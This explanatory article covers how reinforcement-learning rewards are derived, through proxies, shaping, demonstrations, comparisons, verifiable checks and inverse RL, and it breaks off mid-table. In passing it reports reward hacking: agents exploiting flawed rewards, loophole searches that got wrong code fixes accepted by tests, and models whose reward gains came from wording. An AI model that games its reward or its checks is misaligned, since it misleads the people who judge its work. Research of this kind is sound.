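# How reward signals for reinforcement learning are derived: demonstrations, human comparisons, proxy measures and foundation models

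## What a reward signal is and why it has to be derived

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. As it acts, it receives numbers called rewards, and over many attempts it changes its behavior to collect more reward. Programs have learned board games, robot control and parts of language use this way. In a board game the reward is easy to state, because the rules determine who wins. Most tasks people want to give a machine come with no such number, so somebody has to produce one. People have done this with hand-written formulas, expert demonstrations, human judgments about which of two attempts is better and, more recently, the help of large pretrained models.

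### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S (for a robot, where it stands and what it is carrying), a set of actions A, and a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to rewards that arrive later.

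The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory is its return. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return, which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

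where E averages over the chance element in both the transitions and the policy.

The discount factor γ affects how an agent behaves. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a task with a single reward of 1 at the end. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so agents have a mild incentive to finish sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. For a task of known length, γ can be 1.

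The environment fixes S, A and T, as Yu and colleagues point out, but the task's designer has to craft R. Physics determines what happens when a robot's wheels turn, but a person has to decide how bad it is to flatten a tulip. This is often easy to miss in standard research environments because they come with a reward already in the code. Somebody still had to write that reward. For example, the reward for a popular simulated walker adds up terms for staying upright and moving forward and subtracts a penalty for effort.

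### A courier robot with three routes

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a garden and can take one of three routes. The short route takes 2 steps and crosses a flower bed. The path takes 4 steps and the detour takes 8, and neither crosses a bed. A reward of −1 per step and −5 per bed crossed exactly captures how the garden's owner weighs speed against flowers. Future rewards are not discounted.

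| Route | Steps | Beds crossed | Return under the true reward | Return under "−1 per step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1 | −7 | −2 |
| Path | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Detour | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

The owner wants the robot to stay on the path. If the designer thinks only about delivery times and sets the reward to −1 per step, the robot will drive through the flowers on every trip, even though the learning algorithm works correctly. Leaving a quantity out of a reward has the same effect as declaring that it doesn't matter.

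The designer must also make the penalty for the flowers large enough. With a penalty of 1.5 per bed, the short route returns −3.5 and still beats the path. The two routes tie at a penalty of 2, and the robot avoids the flowers only if the penalty is higher than that. So the designer needs to know how much a bed matters to the owner compared with a step, which can't be learned by measuring the garden.

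Professionals also get such weights wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return. The team then calculated how rare collisions would have to be before each reward function favored driving over staying parked. None of the nine required collisions to be rarer than the team's rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. Only one of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.

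### Objective, reward and behavior

The courier example involves three things that are easily confused: the true objective (what the owner wants), the reward in use (the number the robot trains on) and the resulting behavior. A robot that trains on the true reward but stops learning too early may settle on the detour, which is a failure of learning. The robot in the flower bed learned successfully, but from a wrong reward. The owner sees a badly behaved robot in both cases and has to look at the return to tell which fault caused it.

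*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems in which language models write and revise reward code, includes such a check. The researchers trained simulated humanoids to walk and to crawl. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reward that ships with the benchmark, and raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both members of the research team, so their scores carry little weight. Stronger evidence comes from policies that the team scripted by hand to hop facing backward or rock in place. These earned a comparable reward, so oddities of training cannot fully explain the result. Behavior that scores well on the reward in use but badly on the true objective is usually called reward hacking.

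Even if the designer can write down the true objective, it may not be the best reward to train on. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces to Singh and colleagues in 2009 the distinction between the reward an agent learns from and the "fitness" by which the designer judges the trained agent. The best reward is the one that maximizes E[F(A(R))], where A(R) is the policy that learning produces from reward R and F is the designer's evaluation of that policy. R and F need not agree. For example, a robot rewarded only when a parcel arrives has a faithful signal, but it has little to learn from if it almost never reaches the right door by chance. A denser reward, which gives feedback more often, speeds up learning but may train the robot to do something other than deliver parcels.

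Deriving a reward also assumes that some reward can express the true objective. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single received number. Google DeepMind (2021) asked whether Alice, who has a task in mind, can always find a reward function that conveys it to Bob, a learning agent. For some tasks, no such function exists if the reward may depend only on the agent's most recent experience.

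Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the exact conditions. They start from preferences over histories, including gambles between histories, and require five things of them:

- Completeness: the preferences rank any two options, or call them equally good.
- Transitivity: they never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing the same third option, with the same probability, into both sides of a choice does not reverse it.
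- Continuity: some gamble between the best and the worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, between 0 and 1, which serves as the discount for that experience.

A reward on the latest observation and action can express a goal if and only if all five conditions hold. The last condition fails even in the garden example if the owner minds the second ruined bed more than the first. Crossing one bed would then have to increase the loss from crossing another, and a factor of at most 1 cannot do that. Letting the robot observe how many beds it has already crossed fixes the problem. Completeness is harder to fix. Having no view on how to trade justice against mercy is different from being indifferent between them, and a single number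 cannot represent that difference. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the reward hypothesis among three implicit assumptions that the field should relax. Murphy notes that most work nevertheless assumes a reward on the current state and action is enough.

### Where the reward can come from

A designer who cannot write down the right reward can derive a reward from three sources. The first is a measurable proxy, such as the step count or a sensor that registers a delivered parcel. The second is demonstration, where the owner steers the robot through the garden a few times and an algorithm infers which reward would make those routes sensible. The third is comparison, where the owner looks at two routes and picks the better one.

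Foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, are a newer source of reward signals. A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely in a given context, which also lets it write code and answer questions. A vision-language model processes both images and text, so it can, for instance, rate how well a picture fits a description.

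*The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models writing the code of a reward function or producing a score directly. They can also make comparisons in a person's place. Their use as a source of demonstrations is the least documented. Yu and colleagues list only human sources of demonstrations, although Schoepp and colleagues mention KALM, a system in which a foundation model generates imaginary trajectories.

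### The Boltzmann-rational model of choice

Demonstrations and comparisons are both choices that a person makes, and a choice is evidence about a reward only given some assumption about how people choose. The simplest assumption is that they always pick the best option. It is too brittle, because a single slip would then rule out the true reward for good. The standard alternative is Boltzmann-rational choice, which makes better options likelier without making them certain:

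P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the return of option c, the sum runs over all the options c′ that the person could have chosen, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, the probability piles up on the best option. For an owner choosing among the courier's three routes, with the true returns of −7, −4 and −8, the model gives:

| β | Short | Path | Detour |
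|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.2 | 27.5% | 50.0% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 93.6% | 1.7% |

Mistakes are more likely when the returns are closer together. If the owner sees only two routes and β is 1, they choose the path over the short route 95% of the time, but the short route over the detour only 73% of the time, because those two returns differ by one point. With two options, the formula reduces to a logistic function of the difference in returns, which is the Bradley–Terry model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the common form of that model sets β to 1.

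Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same formula covers many kinds of human feedback, which differ mainly in the set of options the person chooses from. A comparison offers two trajectories, while a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown. Nobody lists those options, so the robot has to guess them and can guess wrong. For example, if an owner who has never noticed the path demonstrates the short route, a robot that assumes the owner knew all three routes will conclude that flowers do not matter.

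Bayes' rule uses this formula to infer the reward from the owner's choice. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to two rewards, the true one and "−1 per step", and the owner picks the path. With β = 1, that choice has probability 0.94 under the true reward and 0.12 under the other, so the probability of the true reward rises from 50% to 89%. With β = 0.2, it rises only to 60%. If the owner instead picks the short route by mistake, the probability of the true reward drops to 5% for a robot that assumes β = 1. For one that assumes β = 0.2, it drops only to 35%, and the robot can recover with a little more evidence.

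That asymmetry matters in practice because researchers often leave β at 1 or fix it by rule of thumb. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in simulated grid worlds that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. They also tried estimating β by asking people for feedback on a reward the robot already knew. In a study with seven users, using the estimate helped with demonstrations, which users gave through deliberately slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, where people were nearly always right. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the simulations and the arithmetic above. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes a fixed β as the standard approach.

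Jeon and colleagues derive this formula as the distribution that assumes least (the one with maximum entropy) about a person whose choices fall, on average, a set distance short of the best. That makes it a reasonable default, but it doesn't show that people choose this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models as an equally intuitive account. In these models, random noise shifts each option's value, and the person picks the option whose value is then highest. The formula also doesn't describe someone who is still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) handles this case by adding the assumption that the person's estimates improve over time.

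Systematic errors are harder to handle. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β still improved the inferred reward when people were short-sighted, but did no better than using the default β when people overrated or underrated the chance of good outcomes.

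## Proxy rewards: written formulas, goal distances, automatic checks and curiosity

Demonstrations and comparisons take a person's time for every piece of evidence. With a proxy reward, a person only has to choose a measurable quantity and decide how to score it once, and a computer can then score millions of attempts. This works as long as a higher score still means a better result as the agent learns to raise its score.

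### Weighted sums of features

The simplest proxy is a formula that multiplies several measured quantities, called features, by weights and adds up the results:

R(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + …

The courier's reward of −1 per step and −5 per flower bed is a formula of this kind. So is the simulated walker's reward, which Yu and colleagues take from Gym-MuJoCo, a standard set of test environments. The simulator supplies the features, and the agent receives a reward at every step, so it has plenty of feedback.

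It is hard to predict from the formula how the weights will affect behavior. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps but ends early if the walker falls. Each step earns 1 point for staying up and another for moving forward, minus 0.2 for the effort of moving. Standing still for the whole run earns 1,000, while walking and falling after 400 steps earns 720. Walking scores higher only if the walker stays up for at least 556 steps, and a policy that learns to stand first may never walk that long. A larger weight on forward movement helps, but it also makes a fast gait that ends in a fall more attractive. Weights that suit flat ground may fail on stairs, so some methods treat a written formula as evidence about the true objective rather than as the objective itself.

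### Goals and distances

A designer who can describe the finished state does not need weights. The reward is then 1 if the state meets the goal and 0 otherwise, as with the courier's reward for a delivered parcel.

Such a reward is sparse, so the agent depends on reaching the goal by chance. Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained simulated robot arms on sparse rewards in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Runs that reached the goal by chance soon converged on the best policy, while many others never reached it and learned nothing.

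The usual remedy is to reward closeness:

R(s, g) = −d(φ(s), ψ(g))

Here g is the goal, φ and ψ map the state and the goal into a common representation, and d measures the distance between them. A spatial distance compares positions or images, either directly or in a representation that a neural network has learned. A temporal distance estimates how many more steps the agent needs to reach the goal. The goal can also be a sentence, in which case a vision-language model scores how well a camera image matches it.

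The courier's garden, drawn as a grid, shows the difference between spatial and temporal distance. The door is two squares east of the robot, and the flower bed fills the square between them. The path goes one square north, two east and one south. The detour goes three south, two east and three north. If a wall replaced the flower bed, the first step along the path would increase the spatial distance from 2 to 3, so the reward would fall even though the robot was going the right way. The temporal distance would fall from 4 to 3. But a network has to be trained to estimate temporal distance, and its estimates may be poor in places the agent has rarely visited.

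Neither distance accounts for damage along the way. With the flower bed back in place, if the reward after each step is minus the distance, the total is −1 on the short route, −6 on the path and −22 on the detour, so the robot takes the short route through the flowers.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A designer can also keep the goal reward R and add an extra reward F to guide the agent. In this method, called reward shaping, the agent trains on R + F, but the designer still judges it by R.

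One obvious way to guide an agent is to give it a bonus for progress. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 meters in radius, around its starting point. Klassen (2016) retells this case in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

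The paper that the slides explain and take their title from, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), showed how to avoid this. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and set

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Every policy that is optimal for R + F is then also optimal for R, and the reverse holds too.

The proof takes a few lines. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that return into the next reward and the best continuation:

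Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Under standard conditions the equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ gives the highest returns under the shaped reward. Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it cannot change which action is best.

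Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of addition, apart from rescaling the reward, can lead to a worse policy in some environment. A designer who uses one therefore has to rely on knowledge of the particular environment.

In the courier example, let Φ be minus the distance to the door, with no discounting. F is then +1 for a step nearer and −1 for a step away. The table compares this with a bonus of 3 for each step nearer and no penalty for steps away.

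| Route | Steps nearer | Steps away | True return | With potential-based shaping | With one-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 0 | −7 | −5 | −1 |
| Path | 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 | 5 |
| Detour | 5 | 3 | −8 | −6 | 7 |

Potential-based shaping adds 2 to every route. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum reduces to the last potential minus the first, 0 − (−2) = 2. The one-sided bonus ranks the detour highest, and the robot can earn even more by never arriving. Stepping back and then forward loses 2 and earns 3, so each repetition adds 1 to the return. A bonus below 2 would have been harmless here, but the designer would have to know that limit.

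With discounting, a robot can earn a shaping reward for standing still. At γ = 0.9, a robot that stays two squares from the door earns 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 at every step. Over an endless run, this adds up to a discounted total of 2. Shaping adds the same amount to each of the three routes, so standing still gives the robot no advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that single steps around a loop can earn a positive shaping reward, but no policy can gain by looping.

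For the guarantee to hold in endless tasks, the potential must be bounded. To preserve it in tasks that end, designers normally set the potential to zero at every terminal state. If the courier could also end a run by parking in a shed with a potential of 5, shaping would add 5 more reward for parking there than for delivering the parcel.

The theorem concerns which policy is best, but the choice of potential also affects how quickly the agent learns, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. The ideal potential is V*(s), the highest return available from each state. The best action then has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action a negative one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. V* is unknown until the task is solved, but a rough estimate can help. In a grid world where moves succeeded 80% of the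 time, Ng, Harada and Russell set the potential to minus the estimated number of steps left, which they calculated by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8. In another, where the agent had to collect flags in order, they based the potential on the number of flags collected. They report that shaping substantially reduced learning time.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explained why this works. Many learning algorithms keep a table of estimated Q-values and correct it after each step. An agent that starts with Φ in its table and receives no shaping makes the same corrections as one that starts with zeros and receives the shaping reward. Under common rules for choosing actions, the two also behave identically. A potential is therefore a first guess, correctable by experience, about how good each state is. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming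 that the equivalence extends to neural networks.

### A potential built by a vision-language model

Someone still has to supply the potential. Müller and Kudenko handed that job to a vision-language model. In their method, VLM-PBRS, the designer writes only a short description of the goal. The agent explores for a while and stores camera images. A program then draws random pairs of images and prompts the model to describe what they have in common, how they differ with respect to the goal, and which is closer to it. A neural network r fits these answers with the Bradley–Terry model, and its score for a state becomes a potential:

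Φ(s) = 0.9 · sigmoid(r(s)), or 0 if s is terminal

The sigmoid maps every score to a value between 0 and 1, so the potential stays below the goal reward of 1. The agent trains on the shaped reward, collects new images and repeats the cycle.

The experiments covered seven tasks for simulated robot arms, such as pressing a button or opening a microwave. The vision-language models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Müller and Kudenko compared their method with the sparse reward alone, with dense rewards that people designed using exact object positions, and with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as a reward. They added the sparse reward to RL-VLM-F to make the comparison fair. They trained each combination five times.

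The models' answers were poor. On the four tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, one model's accuracy ranged from 48% to 59%, where always naming the same image would score 49.5%. It picked the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of their order. On three kitchen tasks, another model reached 60% to 75%.

Despite this, VLM-PBRS learned faster than the sparse reward on the five tasks where the answers beat chance, though less reliably in the kitchen. On the button task, where the answers were 59% accurate, it outperformed the human-designed reward. On the two tasks with chance-level answers, it was only slightly better than the sparse reward. RL-VLM-F helped on two tasks but interfered with learning on three, because its mistakes became part of the objective.

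Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and ran the door task 20 times at each accuracy level. Even when every answer was wrong, the agent started slowly but eventually did better than with the sparse reward alone. They suggest that a misleading potential can still make the agent explore more. If so, part of the method's advantage over the sparse reward does not depend on what the vision-language model recognizes in the images.

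In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, provided each step uses γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s), where Φₖ₊₁ is the potential when the agent arrives in s′ and Φₖ is the potential when it leaves s. VLM-PBRS instead recalculates all its stored rewards whenever the network improves. In Bahrpeyma's analysis, each recalculation produces a valid shaped task, but the agent solves a series of different tasks. The theorem does not show that learning converges in this case, so the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

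### Rewards for novelty

Distances and potentials require some idea of where the goal is. Without one, a designer can reward the agent for exploring. Researchers call such rewards intrinsic, because they do not depend on the task, and call the task reward extrinsic.

One intrinsic reward is prediction error. The agent trains a network alongside its policy to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its reward is the size of the error. Familiar places become predictable and stop giving reward, so the agent moves on. This method fails where events are random. The courier could never learn to predict leaves blowing in the wind, so it would keep getting rewards for staying near a tree in autumn. A variant trains the network to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. That output depends only on the agent's current observation, so there is no random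 next state to predict.

Another approach counts the agent's visits to each state and gives larger rewards for states it has visited less often. Counting is simple on a grid, but a robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice. In such cases, researchers group similar states or estimate how common a state is among those already seen. Yu and colleagues also describe empowerment, which rewards an agent for reaching states where its actions have the most influence on what happens next.

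A common way to combine the two kinds of reward is a weighted average:

r = λ · r_int + (1 − λ) · r_ext

Suppose the courier receives an intrinsic reward of 1 for each square it has never entered. This bonus adds up to 2 on the short route, 4 on the path and 8 on the detour. At λ = 0.5, the path and the detour tie with a total reward of 0. At a higher λ, the detour has the highest total. Once the robot has entered every square, the bonus disappears and the true reward alone determines the best route again. A bonus that never fades, like the one from the leaves, can permanently change the final policy.

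Potential-based shaping would prevent that, but novelty is hard to express as a potential because it depends on the agent's history as well as its current state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) develops a way to convert intrinsic rewards into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a general conversion in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can change the best policy. Behboudian's team proposed shrinking the extra reward to zero by the end of training.

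### Automatic checks on a language model's answers

Training a language model to solve math problems also uses a sparse goal reward. The state is the text so far, each action adds a word or part of a word, and the run ends with an answer that a program can often check. The program can compare the answer with a stored solution, run generated code on test cases (unit tests), or pass a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with making the approach popular.

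*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards. One was for a correct answer, and the other was for putting the reasoning between designated tags. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the algorithm scored each solution relative to its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Under the correctness reward alone, if 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

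DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs. Correctness checks did not stop DeepSeek-R1-Zero from mixing languages and writing text that was hard to read, so for the final DeepSeek-R1 the company added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance. For general questions, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek did use learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

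According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models relied on verifiable rewards by October 2026, and researchers were extending the approach to medicine, science and writing. Training on tasks with automatic checks can also improve performance on tasks without them. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on math problems with an answer check. Its score on a math test rose from 71.6 to 79.8, and its score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 26.5 to 64.2. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may come from learning to respond in a usable form, since the model had not yet been trained as an assistant.

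Partial credit sometimes works better than an all-or-nothing check. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with under a billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. The model did better when it received partial credit for overlapping words than when it was rewarded only for exact matches, even when success was measured by exact matches. This may be because partial credit separates the attempts within a group when none is fully correct, but the experiments do not establish this. They cover one model and three training runs per reward.

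Good tests are also scarce. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 24,000 contest problems with verified tests and reached an average of 37.0% on four programming benchmarks. With a dataset of synthetic problems and tests, the same model reached 33.5%. The team also trained a reward model on programs that the verified tests had sorted into passes and failures. Replacing the tests with this reward model's scores raised the average from 37.0% to 38.6%, and from 39.1% to 43.4% for a larger model. The team gave a score of 0 to any program that did not parse, to block an easy exploit. Training with two existing reward models gave worse results than training with the tests, which fits DeepSeek's caution. The new reward model still depended on verified tests for its training data.

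Some checks are much more reliable when they reject an output than when they accept one. For example, it is easier to find a specific error in a plan than to confirm that it has none. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses such cases with a method that learns from the rejections.

### How often the checks are wrong

A checker can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Which mistake is more common depends on the check, as these figures collected by Gupta and Joshi show.

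| Check | Typical mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a stored answer | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected format | 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on the math test MATH-500 |
| Unit tests | Accept programs with errors the tests miss | A search for loopholes got a known-incorrect fix accepted on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks |
| Proof checker | Accepts a valid proof of a statement that does not match the original problem | 84.5% precision when a program translated answers into formal statements before proving them |
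| Language model as judge | Accepts wrong answers | 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500 |

Many false negatives have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four common math checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so it could reject a correct answer because of an added full stop. Another checker accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. These percentages are not error rates in actual training, because Xin built the variants systematically and models do not produce them equally often.

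If mistakes are random, a simple formula predicts their effect. Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate. The expected reward is ρ⁺ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ⁻ for a correct one, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A perfect checker has a J of 1. The rates in the table give a J of about 0.90 for answer matching and 0.50 for the language-model judge, so the judge's signal is a little over half as strong. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below 0 it favors wrong answers.

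Experiments partly support this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. The results for Qwen models also need caution. In another study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same test by 21.4 points. The model could also complete many of the test's problems from their opening words, which suggests it had seen them in training. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous than random ones, and can make training collapse even when they are rare at first.

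### Rewarding the outcome or each step

An answer check rewards only the outcome. A solution that reaches the right number through two canceling errors scores 1, and a long, careful solution with a slip in the last line scores 0. Step rewards are meant to fix this. They come from a process reward model, a network that scores each step of the reasoning. The courier would then get feedback at every turn instead of only at the door.

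If the step scores are used as a potential on the text so far, with a potential of zero at the end and no discounting, the shaping theorem applies and every complete answer to a question has the same total added to its reward. If the reward instead adds up positive scores, a solution can get a higher reward just by having more steps.

The scores are also less reliable than an answer check. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used collection of step-by-step judgments, are wrong. They also report that a model trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its solutions, which suggests that much of the gain came from wording. In another study, a small model trained on such scores fell from 71% to 31% on grade-school math problems. Using the process reward model only for groups in which every attempt had failed,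 where an answer check provides no signal, avoided this problem.

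## Inverse reinforcement learning by comparing the expert with other policies

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations, such as the courier's owner steering the robot around the flower bed. This is useful when a goal is easier to show than to measure. The earliest methods assume that the demonstrator acts optimally or nearly so, and look for a reward under which the expert's policy scores higher than the alternatives. Later methods allow for noisier experts.

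### When a known policy is optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with the easiest case, in which the number of states is finite, the learner knows the transition probabilities, and the expert's policy gives an action for every state. The reward depends only on the state, so it can be written as a list R with one number per state. The symbol a₁ denotes the expert's action in each state.

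For each action a, let Pₐ be a table in which each row gives the probabilities of the next state after taking a. Let V list the expert's expected return from each state. These returns satisfy the Bellman equation for the expert's policy:

V = R + γPₐ₁V, so V = (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if the expert can never gain by departing from it for one step. The current state's reward is the same whatever the expert does, so only the value of the next state matters, and a₁ must do at least as well as any other action: Pₐ₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

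(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The inequality must hold in every state. Since R is the only unknown, this gives one linear constraint on the reward for each state and each alternative action.

### Choosing one reward among many

Any reward that is the same in every state, such as zero everywhere, satisfies all these constraints because it makes every policy equally good. Useful rewards are not unique either. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) show in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if some reward makes the expert's action strictly the best in every state, infinitely many do, even if rewards that differ only in scale count as one.

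Ng and Russell narrowed the choice with two rules of thumb. The reward should separate the expert's action from the next-best action as widely as possible, and it should be simple. They wrote this as an optimization problem:

maximize Σₛ minₐ [ (Pₐ₁(s) − Pₐ(s))(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R ] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and |R(s)| ≤ R_max

Here Pₐ(s) is the row of Pₐ for state s. Without the bound R_max, doubling the reward would double the separation, so the problem would have no solution. The penalty λ pushes the reward toward zero in states that contribute little. The whole problem can be written as a linear program, a standard form that computers solve efficiently.

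Suppose the courier's world has only two squares, a path and a flower bed, and the robot can choose either one at every step. The expert always chooses the path, so the condition reduces to R(path) ≥ R(bed). With R_max = 1 and λ below 2, the program returns 1 for the path and −1 for the bed. With λ above 2, the penalty outweighs the separation and the program returns 0 for both. The program can put the squares in the right order, but R_max and λ, not the expert's behavior, determine the sizes of the rewards.

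In practice the learner often has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. For their version of the method, Komanduru and Honorio prove that a number of samples proportional to n² log(nk)/β² is enough, where n is the number of states, k is the number of actions and β is the margin by which the expert's action can beat the others, so halving β quadruples this number.

### Matching the expert's features

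A separate reward for every state is impractical in large problems, and experts rarely supply a complete policy. Ng and Russell also proposed an algorithm that uses sampled trajectories to compare the expert with a growing list of computed policies. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng developed this idea into a method with guarantees.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

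μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

Because the reward is linear, the policy's expected return is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return under any weights, including the expert's. If the match is only approximate, the returns are still close. Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations, which the learner estimates by averaging over the demonstrations. If μ(π) is within a distance ε of μ_E, then

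|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

for any weights whose length ‖w‖ is at most 1. The learner can thus perform nearly as well as the expert without ever finding the expert's weights. The algorithm looks for such a policy in four steps:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
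3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy under these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The second step, called the max-margin step, maximizes t subject to w · μ_E ≥ w · μ(πⱼ) + t for every policy πⱼ on the list. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) describes the loop as constraint generation. Comparing the expert with every possible policy at once would take an exponential number of constraints, so the algorithm adds only the policies that rank highest under its latest weights.

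### The courier example in two rounds

The courier's features are the number of steps and the number of beds crossed. The owner demonstrates the path, which has feature totals of (4, 0). The learner starts with the short route, which has totals of (2, 1). The table shows the weights that the max-margin step finds, rescaled to whole numbers, and each route's return under those weights.

| Round | Weights (steps, beds) | Short (2, 1) | Path (4, 0) | Detour (8, 0) | Learner's new policy |
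|---|---|---|---|---|---|
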